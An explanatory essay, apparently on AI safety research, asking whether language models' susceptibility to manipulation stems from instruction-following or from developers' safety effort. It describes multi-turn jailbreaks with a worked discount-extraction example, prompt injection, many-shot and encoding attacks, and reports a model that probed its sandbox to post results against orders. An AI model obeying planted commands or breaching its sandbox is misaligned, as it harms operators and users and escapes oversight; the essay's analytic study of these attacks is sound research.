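# Is a language model's susceptibility to manipulation a byproduct of its ability to follow instructions?

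## What it means to manipulate a language model over several messages

A large language model is a program that continues text. It repeatedly computes which token (a word or part of one) is likely to follow everything written so far, then adds it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further, so that they tend to answer questions usefully and refuse dangerous requests. Manipulating such a model means using only written messages to get it to produce something that its developer or the business using it has ruled out.

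Some manipulation takes one message, but much of it takes a conversation in which the manipulator tries something, reads the reply and adjusts. Models differ widely in how well they resist. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, and Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran such attacks for the network company Cisco, with success rates from under 10% against one model to over 90% against another. Researchers disagree about the reason. The models that give way may be the most obliging ones, or the ones whose developers did the least to make them resistant.

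### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers make a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text from books, websites and computer code, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The resulting model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular disposition to help anyone. If a user asks it for a recipe, it may well continue the text with a second person asking for a recipe, because forum pages look like that.

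The developer next trains the model to follow instructions, starting with many pairs of instructions and good responses. People or other models then compare alternative responses, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This stage gives the model its instruction-following, which is how reliably it does what an instruction says, and its helpfulness, which is its tendency to try to give users what they ask for.

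The developer then uses much the same methods to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime or for somebody's personal data. In practice this overlaps with the instruction training, since one set of comparisons can reward a good answer to one message and a refusal of another.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which newer models have long since replaced. They noted that developers train a single model on three objectives (language modelling, instruction following and safety) that can conflict over a given message. For example, a refusal is a bad answer by the standard of instruction following. They also noted that pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model may be able to answer kinds of requests that its safety training never covered.

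A business that deploys the model adds a system prompt, a block of instructions that customers normally do not see. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the order of precedence from several developers' documents. The developer's hard rules come first, then the instructions of the platform and of the business, then the user's messages. Web pages, emails and other documents that the model reads have no authority. Text lower in the order should not override text higher up, however official it sounds.

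However, nothing in the model's architecture enforces that order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. The model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and any quoted document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token. Training can only make it tend to favour some parts of that sequence over others. In a chat, the sequence also includes the earlier messages, including the model's own replies.

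### A discount in six messages

Suppose an online furniture shop uses such a model as its sales assistant, and the system prompt forbids discounts. A customer asks for 10% off a £200 garden bench. The assistant politely says it cannot do that.

The customer proceeds in small steps rather than arguing. In the second message, they ask what the shop does when something arrives scratched, and the assistant explains that customers usually get part of the price back. In the third, they mention that a lamp they bought last spring arrived scratched and that they never complained, and the assistant apologises. They then ask whether it would be fair for the shop to make up for that now, and the assistant agrees that it would. In the fifth message, the customer proposes £20 off the bench, calling it a late refund rather than a discount, and the assistant accepts the description. In the sixth, they ask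 for a checkout code to save paperwork, and the assistant writes one that takes 10% off.

The user may have made up the lamp, but the lie would probably have done little in the first message. Each later request was modest given the reply before it, and none repeated the words that the assistant had refused. By the end, the model was continuing a text in which the assistant had apologized and made two concessions, and a third concession fits naturally after those.

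Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post for a Syracuse University law journal, describes a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent about an hour persuading it, until it had raised its offer to 80% off and produced a discount code. The checkout rejected the code, and the owner cancelled the order, which was worth thousands of pounds. The story comes from a single Reddit post from February 2026.

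A better-documented case comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and deal with customers over Slack. Anthropic staff talked the model into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the sense of a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the model announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The model refused when staff tried to get instructions for making harmful substances.

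### Who attacks, and who is in the dark

If the staff had obtained those instructions, that would have been a jailbreak, an attack that gets past the refusals a developer has trained into a model. The discount codes broke only the shop's rules. Damianakis and Psounis treat the two as different kinds of breach, and by their definitions the garden bench case is a "direct prompt injection", in which a user's text overrides the application's instructions. Test results sometimes combine the two. Chang and colleagues count a failure both when a model produces harmful content and when it reveals a system prompt that should have stayed private.

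A single-turn attack tries to get prohibited output with one message. For example, the customer could have opened by claiming, with invented credentials, that the manager had already approved the price. A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over a conversation, and the attacker adapts to the model's replies, as in the bench example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a well-known jailbreak of this type, in which the attacker's messages seem harmless but lead step by step to prohibited output. In both kinds of attack, the user is the attacker and knows what is going on, and the harm falls on the developer or the shop, whose rules the model has broken.

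Prompt injection has a different cast. A third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while it works for somebody else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter asked for an honest assessment and has no reason to think that the answer is anything else. So here the user is the one deceived, and often, as NIST notes, the one harmed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) warns that people often conflate this with jailbreaking, where the adversary is typically the user. (Security researchers call the CV trick "indirect" prompt injection when they need to tell it from the direct kind.)

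### From transcripts to a percentage

Researchers compare models by their attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. A judge decides which attempts succeeded, and it may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Large tests often automate the whole process. In the setup NIST describes, an attacker model writes the messages, a target model answers them, and a judge rules on the result. Chang and colleagues used this setup with a language model as judge, and they warn that it may count some failed attempts as successes and some successful ones as failures.

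Imagine that a tester makes ten attempts on the furniture shop's assistant, two for each of five goals.

| Attempt | Goal | What the assistant did | Success, according to the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% discount | Refused throughout | No |
| 2 | 10% discount | Wrote a working code in its sixth reply | Yes |
| 3 | Free delivery | Granted it in its third reply | Yes |
| 4 | Free delivery | Granted it in its fifth reply | Yes |
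| 5 | Refund for an item never bought | Refused throughout | No |
| 6 | Refund for an item never bought | Kept asking for an order number | No |
| 7 | The shop's wholesale prices | Refused throughout | No |
| 8 | The shop's wholesale prices | Listed prices that it had made up | Yes |
| 9 | A bench held for a month without a deposit | Refused throughout | No |
| 10 | A bench held for a month without a deposit | Agreed in its fourth reply | Yes |

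The judge marked five of the ten attempts as successes, so the success rate is 50%. If we count goals instead, the same transcripts give a rate of 80%, because the tester reached four of the five goals at least once. Conley and Chang count attempts and score each one as pass or fail.

Attempt 8 is hard to score because the prices were false. The tester learned nothing, but a judge that sees only the transcript cannot know that. A judge with the shop's real price list would have answered no, and the rate would have been 40%. In their own tests, Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the prohibited topic as a success for the attacker, whether or not it was accurate.

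### The byproduct view and the effort view

The byproduct view is the claim that better instruction-following or greater helpfulness itself makes a model easier to manipulate. A manipulator makes requests, and developers train models to grant requests, so the more successful that training is, the more a manipulator can exploit.

The effort view is that models differ in susceptibility mostly because their developers differ in alignment effort, meaning the data, compute, testing and staff time they put into making a model refuse harmful requests and resist attack.

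The byproduct view goes back to the conflict of objectives that Wei and colleagues described, and NIST lists exploiting a model's tendency to follow instructions as one way of attacking it. The clearest official statement of the effort view is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute issued in December 2025. The institute, which tests developers' systems by attacking them, concluded that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources behind them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies recalled an earlier hope that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers. He said the improvements so far had come from investment instead.

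People on both sides can agree about any single conversation. Someone who holds the effort view can accept that the customer got the cheap bench by exploiting the assistant's helpfulness. The two sides disagree about why one model writes the code and another does not.

Anthropic's AI-run shop shows how hard it is to settle the question from one case. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the experiment's second phase, which used newer Claude models. The company suspected that many of the shopkeeper's problems came from its training to be helpful. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, which ran on the same underlying model and was supposed to keep it to business targets. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. This fits the byproduct view rather well, since other forms of generosity increased when one was curbed.

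But better prompts did help against the unwise discounts, even though Anthropic had not trained a model for shopkeeping or added new defences against this sort of pressure. The effort view looks more plausible if modest work on instructions could help that much. However, the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals by then, which may account for some of the improvement.

If the byproduct view is closer to the truth, a developer who makes an assistant more useful also makes it easier to manipulate, and a buyer who wants a resistant model must accept a less useful one. If the effort view is closer, developers can work to reduce the weakness, and a high attack success rate mostly reflects priorities that they could change.

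Safeguards can reduce a model's susceptibility to manipulation without removing it. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time needed rose from ten minutes of an expert's work on one system to more than seven hours on another released six months later. The increase came after several companies had added further safety training and monitoring software outside the model.

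## Instruction-following, helpfulness and capability are different things

According to the byproduct view, a model is susceptible to manipulation because it is good at following instructions or being helpful. A model can have either of these traits without the other, or without general ability, and can also be capable without having either. The three are easy to group together because the best-known models have them all, but they expose a model to manipulation in different ways.

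### How researchers measure the three

The standard test of instruction-following is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, using 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. In one of its 541 prompts, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but does not check who built the rink, so a wrong answer passes if it is short enough.

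In 2023, GPT-4 met every demand in 77% of IFEval's prompts. By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's short list of demands. They wrote 58 new demands (for example, to use two statements for every question) for a new test, IFBench, on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Other successors to IFEval use longer and messier instructions. Those in AgentIF, as described in *SEIF* (2026), come from real applications and average 1,723 words and about 12 demands each.

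Helpfulness means trying to give users what they want, and researchers usually approximate it with preference ratings. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) explains that in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a language model either grades a response or compares it with another. These ratings depend on both how good the answer is and whether the model tried to give one, so they mix helpfulness with capability.

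Capability is general knowledge and reasoning. MMLU-Pro tests it with questions in subjects from physics to law, and GPQA with graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Capability tests can also measure some instruction-following, because the marking program has to find the answer in the model's response. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), the small model Qwen-2.5-3B scored 17% on a school mathematics test when the marking required an exact format, and much higher when the marking was looser.

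Papers do not always distinguish these terms. *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) chose eight "leading instruction-following" models by their AlpacaEval results, which are closer to a measure of helpfulness. So when a paper reports that good instruction-followers are easy to attack, it matters a lot which test it used to measure instruction-following.

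### How closely the scores move together

Across models, instruction-following and capability scores rise together. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The correlation of each benchmark with that factor (its loading) was 0.861 for IFBench, 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and 0.825 for MMLU-Pro. If the factor is all that two benchmarks have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

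- IFBench and GPQA Diamond: 0.861 × 0.943 ≈ 0.81
- IFBench and MMLU-Pro: 0.861 × 0.825 ≈ 0.71

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that each pair has in common, which is about two thirds for GPQA Diamond and half for MMLU-Pro. The link is strong, but a model can still be good at one and mediocre at the other. None of the ten benchmarks was a preference rating, so the figures provide no evidence about helpfulness.

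Much of the link probably comes from bigger models being better at nearly everything. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 open-weight models to separate general ability from what is specific to each benchmark. General ability grew strongly with model size. The part specific to MMLU-Pro also grew with size, but the part specific to IFEval did not, and depended almost entirely on how people had tuned the model. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) seems to conflict with this, because the only skill it found noticeably correlated with size was a mixture of truthfulness and instruction-following, but that correlation came mainly from one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

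Models with almost the same MMLU-Pro score can have quite different IFEval scores. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scored 32% on MMLU-Pro and its older Llama-2-70B scored 33%. On IFEval, the newer model scored 53% and the older one 43%, although the older one has more than twenty times as many parameters.

Training can also improve one of the three in a model while making another worse. Pyatkin and colleagues further trained a model that already had ordinary chat training, this time on checkable instructions. Its IFEval score rose from 81 to 92 and its IFBench score from 26 to 45, but its AlpacaEval rating fell from 34 to 21 and its score on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, fell from 69 to 66. The researchers give the example of a user who wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Models trained this way tend to put the rule about words ahead of the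 recipe, while most people would rather have the recipe. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that common ways of training a model to reason better made it worse at following instructions.

### Whose instructions?

In the furniture shop, the system prompt forbids discounts and the customer asks for one. The assistant can follow the customer's instruction by writing the code or the shop's by refusing. Either could count as good instruction-following, so the phrase is ambiguous until we say whose instructions count. IFEval cannot resolve this ambiguity, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately removed prompts with contradictory demands.

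A model that always obeys the latest instruction could get a perfect score on IFEval, where instructions don't conflict. But it would be about as easy to manipulate as a model can be in a multi-turn attack, because the manipulator always writes the latest message. Li and colleagues found similar behavior among 2023 models. They gave each model a user's question and some search results, planted a different question in the results, and told the model to ignore any instructions there. The less resistant models did worst when the planted question came at the end. Zephyr-7B did worst overall, although its AlpacaEval score of 91% was higher than those of several much larger models.

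Obeying the latest instruction is often correct. If a customer orders one bench and then writes "make that two", the second message should override the first. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that recency alone does not determine which instruction governs, and that a source may have the authority to direct one task without being allowed to change another. It also recounts a case that OpenAI reported in 2026, in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack but followed a public code repository's instruction to submit them there instead. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and then submitted them.

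*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests whether a model obeys its operator (the business deploying it) over its user, and its user over text it reads, such as a web page. It uses 2,323 conflicts. In some, the system prompt forbids a word and the user asks for it. In others, the user wants a summary of some emails and one of the emails contains an instruction. The 32 model configurations tested handled between 33% and 98% of the conflicts correctly. On average, they followed the system prompt over the user in 85% of cases, but the user over planted text in only 70%, and a model that did well at one did not necessarily do well at the other.

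The results are worse when two whole tasks compete. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), six open-weight models produced exactly the response that the system prompt called for in only 10% to 55% of cases. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three possible causes of such failures: models overlook the conflict, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly in their reasoning but still write a response that breaks the instruction they ranked higher. So a model may need precise instruction-following to resist a user who is trying to talk it out of the operator's rules.

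Helpfulness has the same ambiguity. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats helpfulness as something the model owes to several "principals", namely Anthropic, operators and users. Giving away a garden bench against the shop's instructions is not very helpful by that definition, though it is helpful in the narrower sense of giving users what they ask for. The byproduct view depends on the narrower sense.

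A model can also be very capable but trained to refuse nearly everything. It might have enough knowledge of chemistry to be dangerous and still decline to answer even the ice rink question. It would do badly on IFEval and AlpacaEval, and neither manipulators nor other users would get much from it.

In the opposite case, the model is willing but incompetent. Suppose the shop's assistant agrees to every discount but writes codes that the checkout rejects. It is extremely easy to manipulate, but the manipulator gets no discount. Its preference rating would probably also be low, because it doesn't solve customers' problems even though it tries to do whatever they ask.

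### Three meanings of "byproduct"

People who call susceptibility a byproduct of instruction-following or helpfulness could mean that it is logically necessary, that it is a side effect of how developers currently train models, or only that the two tend to occur together. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

On the **necessity** reading, no model could follow instructions better without becoming easier to manipulate. This is trivially true if only the latest user's instructions count, because obeying a manipulator perfectly is being manipulated. But the claim is false if the operator's instructions also count, because a model that followed the shop's rule perfectly would never write the code.

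A narrower version of the claim is true. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner send the same question about a drug dose, word for word. A model that sees only the text cannot help one and refuse the other, so any model useful to nurses will be of some use to poisoners. But two models that are equally useful to nurses have this problem to the same degree, so it cannot explain why other attacks succeed far more often against one of them.

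Susceptibility to manipulation could be a **side effect** of the training developers now use to improve instruction-following or helpfulness, in which case a different kind of training might avoid it. Pyatkin and colleagues saw such a side effect when AlpacaEval ratings fell, and they suggest reducing it by rewarding models for giving preferred answers as well as for meeting demands. Susceptibility might be reducible too, for instance by training models to rank instructions by their source.

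Models that follow instructions well may also tend to be easy to manipulate, without either trait causing the other. For example, some companies might tune hard for benchmark scores and have little money left for safety work. Their models would follow instructions well and resist manipulation badly, but making one of those models worse at following instructions would not make it harder to manipulate.

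The effort view implies that developers can make a model resistant without making it less useful, which contradicts the necessity claim. It allows for a correlation, and even a modest side effect, provided that differences in effort matter more. The table shows what each claim predicts, other things being equal. A "better follower" is a model that has higher instruction-following scores or is more helpful.

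| Comparison | Necessity | Side effect | Correlation | Effort view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large and a small model from one developer | The better follower is always easier to manipulate | The better follower is easier to manipulate if both had the same safety training | The better follower is easier to manipulate on average, with exceptions | Both resist about equally if they had similar safety work, whatever their size |
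| Equal-sized models from different developers | The better follower is always easier to manipulate | The better follower is easier to manipulate unless its developer did enough safety training to compensate | The better follower is easier to manipulate on average, with exceptions | The model with more safety work behind it resists better, whatever its instruction-following score |
| One model before and after safety training | Resistance improves only if instruction-following or helpfulness falls | Resistance can improve without a fall, but more helpfulness training would then wear some of it away | No prediction | Resistance improves with the amount and quality of the training, and usefulness need not fall |
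| One model on harmful and on harmless requests | A model that readily grants harmless requests also gives way on harmful ones | Some readiness carries over to harmful requests, and targeted training can reduce it | No prediction | The gap widens with effort: the model grants harmless requests and refuses harmful ones even under pressure |

Comparing different developers' models is the least informative of the four, because the models differ in their data, their age and every stage of their training. A result that fits the effort view could equally come from a side effect that one developer had compensated for. The before-and-after comparison is much more informative because it holds nearly everything else fixed. A single model that became clearly more resistant while staying just as useful would refute the necessity claim. Testers have to measure usefulness too, because over-refusal (refusing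 harmless requests) also lowers an attack success rate.

The effort view also has a measurement problem. Panfilov and colleagues suggest the computing power used for safety training as a possible indicator of a model's defences, but note that developers rarely disclose it. Without independent evidence of effort, such as a developer's detailed account of its safety training, the view can explain any result after the fact, because its supporters can always say that a resistant model had more work put into it.

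## The argument that good instruction-followers are easier to manipulate

The byproduct view rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Manipulation works by giving a model something to follow.
2. A model that follows instructions better also follows a manipulator's instructions better.
3. Training that improves following does not improve a model's judgement about whom to follow by as much.

Together these premises imply that good instruction-followers are easier to manipulate. The argument depends on the premise about judgement, because a model that got better at following instructions and at judging whose instructions to follow at the same pace might be no easier to fool than before. Much of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when models were far weaker.

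### Something to follow

Wei and colleagues tested their idea of competing objectives on GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests that it almost always refused when asked directly. In one attack, the user also tells the model to begin its answer with words that sound like agreement. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless, so the model follows it and writes the opening. It then continues by ordinary text prediction, and in the text it learned from, a refusal hardly ever follows an enthusiastic agreement.

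Dictating the opening of the model's response succeeded on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the researchers dictated a neutral greeting instead. Another attack, which banned phrases that refusals usually contain, succeeded on 25%, but never succeeded when its rules were reversed to encourage apologies. These controls are good evidence that the attacks worked because of the content of the instructions, not just the presence of extra text. However, dictating the opening never worked on Claude v1.3, which was also among the best assistants of its day.

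*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) applies the same explanation to multi-turn conversations. The attacker doesn't need to dictate an opening, because developers train a helpful model to do what the user asks from one turn to the next. But it also notes that safety training included few multi-turn dialogues, so models were rarely trained to refuse in the middle of one. That weakness would come from a gap in the training data, which developers could fill, rather than from helpfulness itself.

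### How earlier messages pull a model along

In the furniture shop, the assistant's apologies and concessions became part of the text it was continuing. Experiments on "many-shot jailbreaking" isolate this kind of drift. The attacker fills a long prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant grants one prohibited request after another, and puts the real request at the end. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reports that on Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently.

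*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) examines the long lists of numbers that a model uses to represent the text it reads. The lists for requests that the model refuses tend to resemble each other. Harmful examples made the lists for the final request resemble these less, and more examples had a larger effect. Adding a single example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt substantially reduced the attack's success. When Anil and colleagues instead put examples of refusals at the beginning, the attack's success rate on requests involving deception fell only from 61% to 54%. The models and tests differed, but the contrast suggests that the most recent text influences the model most.

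Current models still show the effect. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested models that read both text and images, and found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples rose. This held for every model tested, from the small Qwen3-VL-2B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. The success rate also rose with the proportion of examples that were harmful, and harmless examples lowered it.

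Manipulating a model is harder in a real conversation than in these experiments. Services such as ChatGPT don't let users insert replies that the assistant never wrote, so an attacker has to get the model to make each concession. The experiments measure how strongly a series of concessions affects the next reply, but not how easily an attacker can get the first one.

Attacks that use invented dialogues also complicate the premise, because the model is continuing a pattern rather than obeying an instruction to behave badly. Pretraining teaches every language model to do this, whether or not it later becomes a good instruction-follower. The second half of Wei and colleagues' opening-words attack also relies on the model continuing a pattern.

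Wei and colleagues also tested a route that exploits "mismatched generalization", their term for pretraining being more varied than safety training. This route has little to do with competing objectives. When they disguised requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 could read them and gave prohibited answers to 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the input.

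A supporter of the byproduct view can reply that GPT-4 still had to follow the disguised request. That is true if "following" means giving any relevant response to any message, but then the claim is only that a model must respond to a manipulator to be manipulated, which is obvious.

How much each route contributes is unclear. Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly, because they could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they left open how well attacks over several rounds would work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two routes a "prominent hypothesis" and says researchers still do not adequately understand why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses Wei and colleagues' 2023 account but tests only the route through unfamiliar inputs.

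### Larger models and planted commands

The best-known evidence that models that follow instructions better are easier to manipulate comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported 11 winners out of 99 entries. One winning task asked models to copy or capitalise sentences. The prompt gave several worked examples and told the model not to follow any instructions in the sentences. The last sentence contained a command, such as to list the Seven Dwarfs, and the correct response was to copy the command without obeying it.

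The researchers scored this task by loss, which is high when a model gives the correct response a low probability. Loss was high for the smallest models and fell as models grew, until training used about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Beyond that point, it rose again in every series of models tested.

McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that the smallest models could not do the copying, medium-sized ones could, and the largest followed instructions well enough to obey the planted command. Among large models, the highest losses came from two series that had received further training based on human ratings, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This looks like what the byproduct view predicts. The researchers thought prompt injection would probably keep getting worse with scale, though they suggested that developers could reduce it by marking which parts of the input were instructions.

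The idea soon appeared in the general literature. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) discusses prompt injection under a heading that joins instruction-following with model capabilities.

### Why a higher loss need not mean more obedience

The loss on one response is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

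loss = −ln(probability of the correct response)

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.4 gives 0.9, and a probability of 0.0001 gives 9.2. The test averages these losses over many sentences, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the result.

Suppose two models each read ten sentences with planted commands. Each model either copies the command or obeys it, depending on which response it assigns a higher probability.

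| Model | Probability of copying correctly | Average loss | Commands obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 on all ten sentences | 0.92 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 0.9 on nine sentences, 0.0001 on one | 1.02 | 1 of 10 |

Model B has the worse loss but is much harder to manipulate. Loss can also rise when behaviour does not change. If model A's probability of copying correctly dropped from 0.4 to 0.1, its loss would rise from 0.92 to 2.30, but it would still obey all ten commands. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might simply have become more confident in wrong answers. The contest's other winning tasks used accuracy and did not have this problem.

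The high losses of the models trained on human ratings are weaker evidence of manipulation than they first appear. Loss measures the probability of one exact response, so a chat model that began with a polite remark would get a high loss even if it never obeyed the command. Anthropic had trained its models to expect a dialogue, but the researchers did not put the test into that format, and they say this may have affected the results.

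### Learning from bad examples

Many-shot jailbreaking provides a second piece of evidence about size. Anil and colleagues measured the loss on the harmful answer, so here a low loss means a more effective attack. With *n* examples in the prompt, the average loss followed a power law:

loss = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting loss, α is how fast the model learns from further examples, and K is the lower limit on the loss. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α. For example, two models with C = 4 and K = 0 would both have a loss of 4 with a single example, which corresponds to a probability of about 2% for the harmful answer. With 64 examples, the loss would be 1.15 for a model with α = 0.3 (a probability of 32%) and 0.5 for a model with α = 0.5 (61%).

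This comparison has fewer confounders than most. All the models came from one developer and had been through reinforcement learning, so differences in alignment effort are unlikely to explain the result. The result also fits the prediction that larger models are easier to manipulate.

But the attack is evidence about learning from examples, which is a different ability from following instructions. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the attack uses a general ability to learn patterns. The two abilities may even conflict. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) found that the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 translated less well when the prompt included a worked example, and suggested that their instruction training had interfered with learning from it.

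Model size is a poor proxy for the ability to follow instructions. Hardy and colleagues found that the part of a model's score that is specific to IFEval depends on tuning, not size. Neither the contest nor the many-shot experiments compared models by how well they followed instructions.

### Following the defender

Some researchers simply assert the link. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending web requests. Commands hidden in web pages made it leak private data in 88% of 480 runs. The researchers argue that a "capability–vulnerability trade-off" would put more capable models at greater risk, because stronger models use tools more reliably and comply more with planted commands. They add that a perfect instruction-follower would carry out such commands exactly as written.

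All 480 runs used the same model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so they can't show how vulnerability changes with capability or instruction-following. Lan and colleagues concede that larger or differently trained models might resist some of the attacks.

Their thought experiment also assumes that a perfect follower would obey the web page, but their own tests of defences suggest otherwise. In the simplest version of the attack, the agent leaked data in all 30 runs. When the researchers told it in the system prompt to treat web content as data and never as commands, it leaked data in 20 of 30. When they also labelled the web content as untrusted, it leaked data in 17. The agent still did badly, but it did better to the extent that it followed the defender's instruction, and a model that followed that instruction perfectly would have leaked nothing.

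Anil and colleagues got a more striking result with the same approach. When they placed written warnings before and after a many-shot prompt containing 205 examples, the attack's success rate on requests involving deception fell from 61% to 2%. They did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful. This defence works only if the model takes notice of the warnings, so better instruction-following could help the defender as much as the attacker.

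One result from Li and colleagues fits the byproduct view better. When their planted questions included a phrase meant to cancel earlier instructions, resistance fell more in the three most resistant models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B) than in the least resistant ones. They suggested that models that understand the prompt better might be easier to compromise in this way. However, a model that already answers most planted questions has little resistance left to lose. Overall resistance also did not track AlpacaEval scores, since Alpaca-7B, which scored only 26%, was among the least resistant models along with the high-scoring Zephyr-7B.

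### A size scan within one family

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that reports success rates rather than losses. It tests prompt injection on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and one of Meta's Llama models, using 480 prompts that combine 40 planted commands, six ways of framing them and two kinds of surrounding data.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Ordinary tasks done correctly | Injection success |
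|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 100% | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 14.8 | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 100% | 27.1% |

Among the Qwen models, success mostly rises with size, then falls by 4.5 percentage points between the two largest. This fall is weak evidence against the trend. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, but if each rate is based on about 480 independent prompts, the difference between the two models has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance. They also had to compress the largest model to fit it on their hardware, which may have changed its behaviour.

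The 15-point rise between the smallest model and the 7B is much harder to attribute to chance, and it gives the byproduct view some support. Part of the rise may reflect the smallest model's incompetence, since it also failed a quarter of the ordinary tasks. But the 3B and 7B models both did every ordinary task correctly, and the 7B was still about 10 points easier to attack than the 3B.

Size and competence don't easily explain the Llama model's result. It is slightly larger than the 7B Qwen and did equally well on the ordinary tasks, but the attack's success rate was 20 points lower. Yu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone does not explain vulnerability, and suggest the training recipe and chat format as possible reasons. Developers choose both, but the difference may not reflect how much effort they made.

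### Learning whom to follow

A model's ability to judge which instructions to follow probably lags behind its ability to follow them. Ordinary instruction training rewards a model for following the instructions in its input, and most of that input contains no attempt to deceive it. Li and colleagues concluded that some of their models had learned to follow any phrase that looked like an instruction, wherever it came from.

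Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not close the gap, because a larger model understands more kinds of input and safety training may not have covered the new ones. They also noted that the method used to train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, trains a model towards preferred answers but penalises it for moving too far from what it learned in pretraining. Safety therefore competes with text prediction even during safety training. They called for "safety-capability parity", or safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

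Anil and colleagues observed a similar lag in their power laws. Ordinary safety training raised C, so attacks needed more examples, but it did not reduce α, the speed at which the model learned from them. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, doubling C forces an attacker to use four times as many examples to reach the same loss. This is a real obstacle because prompt length is limited, but it only delays the attack. Training on many-shot attacks had the same limited effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power-law relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model from another company.

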